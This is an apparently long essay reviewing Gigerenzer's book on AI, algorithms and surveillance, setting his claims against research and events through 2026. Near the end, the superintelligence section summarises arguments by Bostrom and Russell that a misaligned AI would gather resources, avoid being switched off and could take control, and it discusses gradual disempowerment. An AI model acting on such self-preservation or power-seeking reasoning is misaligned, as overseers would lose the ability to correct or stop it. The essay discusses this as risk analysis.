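Researchers disagree about whether heavy social media use is an addiction. The World Health Organization recognises gambling and gaming disorders but has no diagnosis for social media. In 2025 Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood reported that 18% of a sample of American Instagram users felt at least somewhat addicted, while only about 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood think most heavy use is habit. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song use a broader definition, under which people are addicted if using an app now makes them want it more later and they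 use it more than they would like to. They paid some participants to cut down for a few weeks, let others set limits on their phones, and estimated from the results that poor self-control accounts for 31% of social media use. Their definition is close to Gigerenzer's concern that people are losing control of their time, whether or not they have a medical disorder.

American courts have had to deal with the question anyway. A Los Angeles jury decided the first case to reach trial. It found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) dates the verdict to March 25, 2026. A judge refused to overturn it in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta appealed in July, according to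 Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

In August Meta agreed to pay the states and to make its apps safer for children. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that 47 states are included, while Claims Journal reports settlements of up to $18 billion with nearly every state and territory. A second Los Angeles trial ended without a verdict after Meta settled, followed by Snapchat's owner (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). The two teenagers in that case blamed autoplay and infinite scroll, which keep showing content without making users wait for a like. The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people, and thousands of lawsuits are still pending.

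Some governments are setting age limits for social media. Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required the major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Denmark's government announced a political agreement in November 2025 on a limit of 15, though parents could give permission from age 13. Such laws may protect children, but they don't change the advertising model for older users.

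### The privacy paradox

Many people worry about the surveillance, but most say they would not pay to escape it. *Das Privatsphäre-Paradoxon* (Lobe, 2022) describes a 2019 survey of 3,200 people in Germany by Gigerenzer and the insurer ERGO. To stop services such as Facebook and WhatsApp from collecting or passing on their data, 75% would pay nothing, 18% would pay up to €5 a month, and 2% would pay more than €10. Yet 75% also called the loss of privacy the greatest danger of digitalisation, though Forbes puts that figure at just over half. Forbes also reports a similar gap in a survey of 16 countries, where 83% thought privacy on social media important and 28% would pay for it. When ERGO repeated the German survey in 2022, 72% would not pay anything.

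Psychologists and economists call this the privacy paradox. The blogger Precheur (2022), writing about an interview in which Gigerenzer described the surveys, concludes that most people fake their concern because it is expected in polite company.

An experiment by Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein suggests another reason people may refuse to pay for privacy. They offered shoppers a choice between a $10 gift card that kept purchases anonymous and a $12 card that linked purchases to the shopper's name. Of those who had first received the anonymous card, 52% kept it and turned down the extra $2. Of those who had first received the $12 card, only 10% gave up $2 for anonymity. People valued the same privacy much more when they felt they already had it. Gigerenzer's question is about buying back something that many may feel a company had no right to take, so they may refuse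 out of protest rather than indifference.

Many people also don't know what they are agreeing to. In a survey by the German internet industry association eco (2026), 8% of Germans said they read privacy policies in full, and a large majority felt overwhelmed by them. Max Planck Society's *How Germans see personalization of online services* reports that fewer than 60% knew that AI helps customise adverts on social media, and that few used the privacy protections available to them. Gigerenzer said in The Spectator's *'I fear people adapt too much'* (2022) that only one person in seven in his own survey knew a smart TV can record conversations. Users also can't judge an agreement if a company misdescribes it. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found, among other things, that it had misled Facebook users about the privacy of their data. Meta says it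 will appeal.

### Scores for behaviour

Companies and governments can turn such data into scores, then reward people for good scores and penalise them for bad ones. *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from the book, describes a car insurer that gives each driver 100 points a month for each of four features of their driving. A driver loses 20 points for the first rapid acceleration. The insurer publishes the formula, so this "black box" insurance does not use a black-box algorithm. The score can still be unfair, because it penalises driving at night and in cities, which hospital staff may be unable to avoid. The device that records the driving could also report speeding to the police, an idea that a third of the adults Gigerenzer surveyed liked.

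His main example is China's social credit system. As he described it to Behavioral Scientist, a person's score could combine their credit history, criminal record, shopping and political attitudes. Buying baby products would raise it, while buying certain video games or searching for "Dalai Lama" would lower it. People with high scores might get faster hospital treatment, and those with low scores might be unable to buy plane tickets.

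Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School and Vincent Brussee, who wrote a book on social credit, both say that China has no single national score for citizens. Instead, government agencies and courts keep separate blacklists, many of them aimed at companies. Some cities have tried points schemes. In Rongcheng, for example, residents start with 1,000 points. The story about baby products and video games comes from a 2015 interview with a manager of Sesame Credit, a private scoring service that people can choose to join. The travel bans are real and have blocked millions of attempted ticket purchases, but they apply mainly to people a court has listed for disobeying a judgment, often over a debt.

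Gigerenzer was right to call the system experimental and to say that cities were testing it, but he treats the local trials, the court blacklists and the private score as one system. Comparing China with the West, he points out that Western countries have credit scores, that people rate each other on Uber, and that the data broker Acxiom says it holds up to 3,000 data points on each of about 50 million Germans. He warns that somebody could easily combine all this into one score. If China has no single score either, China and the West look more alike, because both have fragmented systems. The important difference is what the state may do with the information. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned AI systems that score people's social behaviour when the score leads to bad treatment in unrelated settings or out of proportion to what they did. Still, in ERGO's 2022 survey about one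 in five Germans wanted a state scheme, while 64% rejected it, down from 68% in 2019.

### False alarms in Cardiff

Gigerenzer also argues that mass surveillance fails at its stated purpose. In June 2017, police in Cardiff used face recognition on crowds at the Champions League football final. The system matched 2,470 faces to its list of suspects, and 92% of the matches were false alarms, according to Science Spies' *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World review* (2022). Simple arithmetic explains this result better than the reviewer's view that it shows algorithms failing in an uncertain world.

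About 170,000 people came to Cardiff for the match. Nobody knows how many of them passed a camera, so suppose that each did so once and that 200 were on the list. If the system recognised 90% of those 200, it would raise 180 correct alarms. If it wrongly matched just 1.35% of the other 169,800, it would raise about 2,290 false ones. Only 7% of the alarms would then be right, although the system would have judged nearly 99% of the crowd correctly. In general,

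share of alarms that are right = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of people who are on the list, h the share of those whom the system recognises, and f the share of everyone else whom it wrongly matches. When p is tiny, even a small f produces mostly false alarms. Gigerenzer told The Spectator that mass surveillance fails "for sheer statistical reasons", and this is the calculation behind it.

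But the calculation depends on f, which has fallen sharply. London's Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025 its cameras scanned more than 3 million faces and raised 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false, or roughly one false alert per 300,000 faces. These are the police's own figures, and they leave out any wanted people the cameras missed. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, which is worrying even though ten cases are too few to measure bias. Still, when only 0.5% of alerts are false, the technique does not fail for statistical reasons. One could even have predicted the improvement from the stable-world principle, because faces change slowly and developers have millions of photographs to learn from.

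A longer list also produces more false alarms, because each added name is another chance of a wrong match. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the police software at one common setting. The software wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 60,000 with 1,000 names on the list, and one in 6,000 with 10,000 names. At the higher rate, scanning 10 million people a day would produce about 1,700 false alarms daily. Gigerenzer's argument therefore holds better for watching a whole country than for a van on one high street. His worry about freedom doesn't depend on false alarms, and a system that works gives a government more reason to use it.

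### Paying, learning and checking

Gigerenzer wants to prevent what he calls technological paternalism, which he defines as "government by algorithms". In this future, companies and governments record what people do, and people trust the resulting advice. He quotes Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who hoped that users would ask Google what job to take. This can happen even if the algorithms work poorly. Gigerenzer told Behavioral Scientist that the paternalists have won once people simply follow the recommendations.

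One remedy is to pay for services with money. Gigerenzer calculated that about £2 a month per person would replace Meta's advertising income. Lobe reports that he rejects the idea that platforms should pay users for their data, because sharing half of Facebook's profit would give each user only 28 cents a month. But the £2 is a worldwide average, and advertisers pay far more to reach people in rich countries. In 2023 Facebook earned over $200 per user in the United States and Canada.

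In September 2025 Meta offered British users Facebook and Instagram without adverts from £2.99 a month, close to Gigerenzer's estimate. But subscribers still get a feed designed to hold their attention, and Meta can still collect data to run it. The European Commission had fined Meta €200 million that April for offering a similar choice between paying and accepting personalised adverts, because users who didn't pay had no option that used less of their data. Richer users can also afford such a fee more easily than poorer ones. According to Morning Star, Gigerenzer also wants governments to stand up to the technology companies and build an alternative internet.

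His other remedy is education. "Smart technology needs smart citizens," he says in BCG Henderson Institute's *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World with Gerd Gigerenzer*. He wants people to learn digital risk literacy, which includes enough statistics to judge an algorithm and enough knowledge of the business to see who profits from it. He and his colleagues call this approach "boosting", and contrast it with nudging, in which an official or a company presents a choice so that people tend to pick the option it prefers. People keep the skills they learn, but a nudge may stop working once it is removed. He was still arguing for boosting in EconTalk's *In Defense of Intuition (with Gerd Gigerenzer)* (2025).

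Lateral reading is a good example of a boost. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University watched professional fact-checkers, historians and students judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often stayed on the page and studied its design or its "About" section, which the site's owners control. The fact-checkers quickly opened new tabs to see what others said about the organisation behind the site, and they reached better conclusions in less time. This lateral reading is a heuristic in Gigerenzer's sense because it ignores most of what is on the page.

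The blogger Performative Bafflement doubts that lessons of this sort will do much for ordinary people. The main example is DARE, an American programme that taught millions of children about drugs and, according to official reviews, did not reduce drug use. The blogger adds that even the best exercise programmes get people to move only about five minutes more a day. The book reports that 96% of 3,446 young people do not know how to check whether a site is trustworthy, which would support the blogger's doubt but overstates the original finding. The study, also from Stanford, gave American high school students several tasks. In one of them, 96% failed to see why a climate website's ties to the fossil fuel industry might make it less credible.

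Trials of lateral reading have had more encouraging results than those of DARE. Wineburg and colleagues (2022) tested six 50-minute lessons with 499 students in ordinary high school government classes. Those who took the lessons improved more at judging online sources than those who had their usual classes. Folco Panizza and colleagues tested a much simpler approach on 5,387 adults in a simulated social media feed. A pop-up with tips on lateral reading made people check more, but it improved their accuracy only when they didn't already know the source. Paying them for correct answers helped more generally, which suggests that motivation is part of the problem.

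Lateral reading is easier to teach than DARE's lesson, which was to resist something tempting, because it takes only a minute and students learn a specific way to do it. But a student who can check a source when a researcher asks may not bother at home. Checking can also backfire. Kevin Aslett and colleagues found in 2024 that people who searched online to evaluate a false news story became about 19% more likely to believe it, partly because their searches turned up other unreliable sites. A useful lesson therefore also has to teach people which search results to trust.

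## How was the book received, and do its claims about AI's limits still hold?

Most reviewers liked the book, but they disagreed about whether it should calm readers or alarm them. Publishers Weekly (May 2022) found "plausible reassurance" in it for people who fear that AI will take over human decisions. Andy Hedgecock, in the Morning Star, read it as a warning that people could "sleepwalk into an era of digital autocracy". The book supports both readings, because Gigerenzer argues both that algorithms won't outthink people and that companies and governments can use algorithms to control people.

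Hedgecock particularly liked that the book examines the financial interests behind AI, which he thought other recent books on AI ethics had failed to do. The publisher, Penguin, quotes Simon Ings of The Times praising it for exposing the "commercial chicanery" behind AI, though publishers choose the most favourable lines from reviews. Penguin also quotes the economist John Kay, who thinks Gigerenzer has shown that people are smarter than computers "where it matters". Kay was already sympathetic, having co-written *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), which relies on the same distinction between risk and uncertainty. Reviews were still appearing in academic journals in 2024, when Michael Laver reviewed the book for *Society*, and Forbes recommended it to people in finance, who he thinks suffer from "Physics envy" and trust elaborate models too much.

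Chen Ly's New Scientist review was favourable overall, but Ly complained that the book sometimes relies on extreme examples and blurs digital technology, smart technology, algorithms and AI. The blurring is a serious problem for the argument, because a failure of one kind of system is little evidence about the others. Google Flu Trends was a linear formula, OkCupid's match score is simple arithmetic, and modern face recognition uses deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of small calculations. Gigerenzer blurred the categories again when The Spectator asked him about the algorithm that graded British pupils after the government cancelled exams in the pandemic. He guessed that it was a simple but secret linear equation, which would make it a good example of secrecy but no evidence about the limits of complex AI.

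The harshest review is *Human relevance's last gasp*, in which the blogger Performative Bafflement gives the book an F. The blogger complains that the book mentions neither the image generator DALL-E nor OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. The complaint is fair, because the book is about what AI will never do. The blogger also accuses Gigerenzer of picking out failures. The book cites the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its Nobel prizes, and the blogger replies that data scientists avoid such flukes by testing models on held-back data. But Google Flu Trends passed that kind of test before it missed swine flu.

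Performative Bafflement is less convincing when it compares algorithms with people. The blogger says algorithms are 10 to 10,000 times better than people at the tasks the book discusses, but in Dressel and Farid's experiment the court tool COMPAS only narrowly beat untrained people. The blogger also says the book offers no useful advice, though Library Journal recommended its tips on digital self-control.

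The 2022 press reviews all came out before ChatGPT, so reviewers had less reason to question the book's boldest claim, that AI lacks common sense and will never become superintelligent.

### Correlations without concepts

According to Ly, the book's main argument is that there is no algorithm for common sense. Gigerenzer defines common sense as "shared knowledge about people and the physical world" that the brain makes possible and that takes little experience to acquire. A neural network that labels photographs learns which pixel patterns go with which label, but in his view it "has no concept of things".

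Gigerenzer's evidence is the odd mistakes that neural networks make. He told Fractal that a child can recognise school buses after seeing one or a few, while a network needs thousands of pictures and may still mistake a pattern of yellow stripes for a bus. Forbes describes a system that captioned a photograph of a plane with its wing on the edge of a highway as a plane parked at an airport. It says such systems may make fewer errors than people but still make some that look insane.

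The mistakes were real, but they don't show that a network can never form concepts. Performative Bafflement points out that the cells in Gigerenzer's own visual system respond only to things like edges, contrast and colour, yet he knows what a bus is.

Results from tests of common sense challenge the book's claims about AI's limits. The Winograd Schema Challenge uses sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and asks what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so the test's designers expected a machine to need some knowledge of both objects. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Vid Kocijan and colleagues, reports that systems using language models scored above 90% by 2019, three years before the book came out in English. Either those systems had some common sense or the test didn't measure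 it. The book also says that a computer with a mind could easily pass a CAPTCHA, the picture puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. In 2024 Andreas Plesner and colleagues at ETH Zurich built a program that solved all the Google picture puzzles they tried.

Researchers can also look for concepts inside a network. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained one only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match. By learning correlations between moves, the network had built something that worked like a picture of the board.

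Othello is a small world with fixed rules. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested a setting closer to ordinary life by training a network on taxi routes through New York. It gave almost perfect directions, but the street map implied by its routes contained roads that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. This illustrates Gigerenzer's point well, since the algorithm worked until its world changed. But the network was small and specialised, and the Othello result shows that such distorted maps are not inevitable.

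Gigerenzer's point about how little experience people need to learn holds up better. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who run a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million words, while leading models learn from trillions. Children clearly learn more efficiently, but that doesn't limit what a machine can do after training on trillions of words.

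### Is a deep network just a regression?

Gigerenzer told Behavioral Scientist that a deep network is "basically a sophisticated version of a regression technique", and that anyone who understands this will see that it can never turn itself into a superintelligence. In his view, making the network more powerful would not change the underlying method, just as a car with a million horsepower would be faster but still a car.

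The description is accurate. A language model chooses each next word, or piece of a word, with the same formula that statisticians use in logistic regression:

probability of word w = exp(u_w · h) / sum of exp(u_v · h) over all words v

Here h is a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far, and u_w is a list of weights for the word w. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. In an ordinary regression, a statistician decides what goes into h, but a deep network calculates h through many layers, and training adjusts every layer until the model gives high probabilities to the words that came next.

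In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer goes further and says that GPT-4 is "basically counting" which passages follow which. That is wrong, because most sensible passages of any real length have never been written before, so a program that only counted would have no counts for them. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible ten-word passages, and a model that trains on 10 trillion words has seen at most about 10¹³ of them. The model has to use h to find what a new passage has in common with old ones.

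The weak part of the argument is the step from "it is a regression" to "its abilities are limited." Mathematicians proved in 1989 that a network with enough units can approximate any continuous relation between inputs and outputs to any desired accuracy, within a bounded range. Although the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the right settings, it means that describing a network's way of learning as regression puts almost no limit on what the network could learn.

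A language model is limited in what it can work out in a single pass through its layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that these limits largely disappear if the model can write down intermediate steps and read them back, as current "reasoning" models do. Given enough steps, it can in principle solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

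Gigerenzer's own theory of the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics also counts against him here. Some of these heuristics, such as expecting this week to be like last week, are far simpler than a regression. If simple rules can add up to human intelligence, it is hard to see why layers of simple statistics could not. He also accepts that deep networks beat every human at Go, so relying on statistics doesn't keep a machine below human level. Any ceiling must therefore depend on the kind of task, as it does under the stable-world principle.

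### The results of 2026

Mathematics looks like an easy success for the principle, since axioms don't change and a computer can check a finished proof. Nautilus' *Looking for signs of intelligence in chatbots* reports that language models, long known for mistakes in basic maths, have solved many problems that had been open for decades. In October 2026 an AI from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) notes that a computer checked the proof. A month later AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

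A problem with fixed rules can still be large, however. Gigerenzer himself notes in *Psychological AI* that the statistician Leonard Savage considered both chess and planning a picnic too intractable for the calculations that suit a lottery. A hard conjecture is harder than chess because nobody has examples of its solution to learn from.

These proofs are hard to reconcile with Gigerenzer's remark to Fractal that more computing power makes algorithms "faster but not smarter". The remark fits Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Joe Hoane, one of its programmers, said it played "through sheer speed of calculation". But a machine can't find a famous proof by quickly trying every possible argument, because there are far too many. Gigerenzer could answer that computing power was not the only cause, since Nautilus links the breakthroughs to newer models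 that learn by trial and error. But those models are still deep networks, and he said that no amount of computing power would make such a network more than a statistical technique.

Hurricanes are a harder case for the principle, because forecasting them means predicting the future. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model forecasts three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, September 2026) found that the DeepMind model had also predicted storms' paths better that season, by up to 30% at five days, than the official forecasts, which come from human experts who can consult all the models. The US National Hurricane Center compares forecasts with a simple baseline that uses a storm's recent movement and the tracks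 of past storms, much as a recency heuristic would. Good models have beaten that baseline for decades.

A defender of the principle can reasonably reply that the physics of the atmosphere is stable even though the weather is not, and that decades of records exist. But this reply doesn't justify Gigerenzer's blunter statement that algorithms are "not good" when someone has to predict the future.

Medicine is closer to what Gigerenzer means by uncertainty. The book lists personalised cancer treatment among the tasks for which AI's power is "often a mirage". *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* applies the stable-world principle to doctors' work and points out that diagnosis often relies on incomplete information and subjective judgement. Yet Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a system that did far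 better than doctors when both had to gather information by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, while generalist physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

The emergency cases are the better comparison, since a generalist would normally send a very hard case to a specialist. But all the cases were simulations with an agreed diagnosis. Real patients forget their symptoms, refuse tests and sometimes recover before anyone knows what was wrong. The study shows that AI can reason well from incomplete information, which the book gives little reason to expect, but it doesn't show how the system would perform when faced with events the simulations left out.

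The best recent evidence for Gigerenzer's view comes from the research group Epoch AI, which tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These results fit Ly's summary of the book, that AI is "in the dark about what is really important", quite well.

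Epoch's tasks, however, are hard to define but not especially unstable, because there is no rule for deciding in advance what makes a finding important. Proofs, storm tracks and diagnoses have a right answer that someone can eventually check, so developers can train and test a model against it. The requirement that a task be "well-defined" has therefore held up better than the requirement that the world be stable. Even so, a model that averages more than 80% of a professional standard has real ability.

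### What Gigerenzer has said since ChatGPT

Gigerenzer has kept the principle and extended it to language models. When Lewis asked in *A Psychologist Explains How AI and Algorithms Are Changing Our Lives* (2023) whether algorithms were still just calculators, Gigerenzer answered, "What else would they be?" He granted that they could now paint and write, but not that they understood text as people do. In LMU's *The walls of the foyer were a riot of colors* (2025), he called ChatGPT "a statistical machine". *Intuition, Heuristics & Prediction* (2026), an April episode of the podcast In Conversation with Nathalie Nahai, is subtitled "The Limits of LLMs in an Unstable World".

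The book says that without understanding, even a good translation system is an "idiot savant", but in a later interview with El Podcast, Gigerenzer listed translation with chess among the things AI does well. Translation is unlike chess, since languages change, sentences can be ambiguous and a text can have several good translations. If translation counts as a stable world, so might many other tasks that people once thought required understanding.

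He has also reported evidence that favours complex models. *Psychological AI* describes a study in which no model beat the recency heuristic at predicting flu one or two weeks ahead, but a neural network did best at three to four weeks. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development lists him as a co-author of *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025), which concludes that complex models are sometimes essential for scientific progress. This conclusion is more favourable to complex models than his advice to Lewis, which was to avoid complex algorithms when a problem is unstable.

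Gigerenzer told Fractal that the way forward was to use research about the mind to give AI causal thinking, intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. Other researchers have since tried to produce human-like judgement mostly through training. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes models that learned from many everyday problems written by a language model. The models matched people's behaviour in 15 experiments on learning and decision making, and adapted to new situations without programmed heuristics. The result suggests that a network can learn the kind of fit between mind and environment that Gigerenzer calls ecological rationality, although laboratory tasks are much tidier than life.

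### Superintelligence and extinction

The harms Gigerenzer fears don't require a very capable machine. He writes that technological paternalism doesn't need "the fiction of a superintelligence". He told The Spectator that superintelligence is "for the movies" and that he fears people will "just lean back". In the LMU interview he said the real danger is the billionaires who control AI. His example was Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which contradicted Musk's claim of a genocide against white South Africans one day and repeated it the next. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions, which supports his point that whoever controls a chatbot can change what it tells millions of people.

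The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have both set out at length the argument that a machine nobody controls could cause human extinction. It assumes that people build a system better than they are at achieving goals in most areas. The system's goals differ from what people want because nobody knows how to specify or train them exactly. Almost any goal gives the system a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. In Russell's example, a robot that has to fetch the coffee can't do so if it has been switched off. If people then fail to stop the system, they may lose everything. The argument doesn't require the machine to be conscious or malicious, or to understand anything as a person does.

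In his interviews, Gigerenzer disputes only the opening assumption. Refuting it would be enough, but the regression argument is too weak to do that. The car analogy also leaves out the reason many people expect rapid progress. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine good enough at designing machines could design a better one, which a car can't do.

Gigerenzer's stable-world principle supports a better argument than the one he uses. To take power, a machine would have to predict how people and governments would react to something without precedent, and he thinks algorithms are worst at that kind of prediction. But the machine would only have to predict better than its opponents, who would face the same uncertainty.

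Some experts share Gigerenzer's scorn. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in an interview with Cerf (*Michael I. Jordan on AI*, 2026) and says it does great harm when it dominates public debate. Much of his argument is about the people who worry, whom he describes as young, naive and with little engineering experience. That description hardly fits Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two other pioneers, who signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

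Gigerenzer also says that stories about superintelligence distract people from actual problems. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about extinction made participants more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. But the experiments measured worry, and politicians and journalists have limited time, so they may still neglect one problem for the other.

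The two sets of fears can also overlap. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control without any sudden takeover, as people hand one decision after another to AI because it is cheaper or more convenient. They treat this as an existential risk, but the process they describe closely resembles Gigerenzer's technological paternalism.
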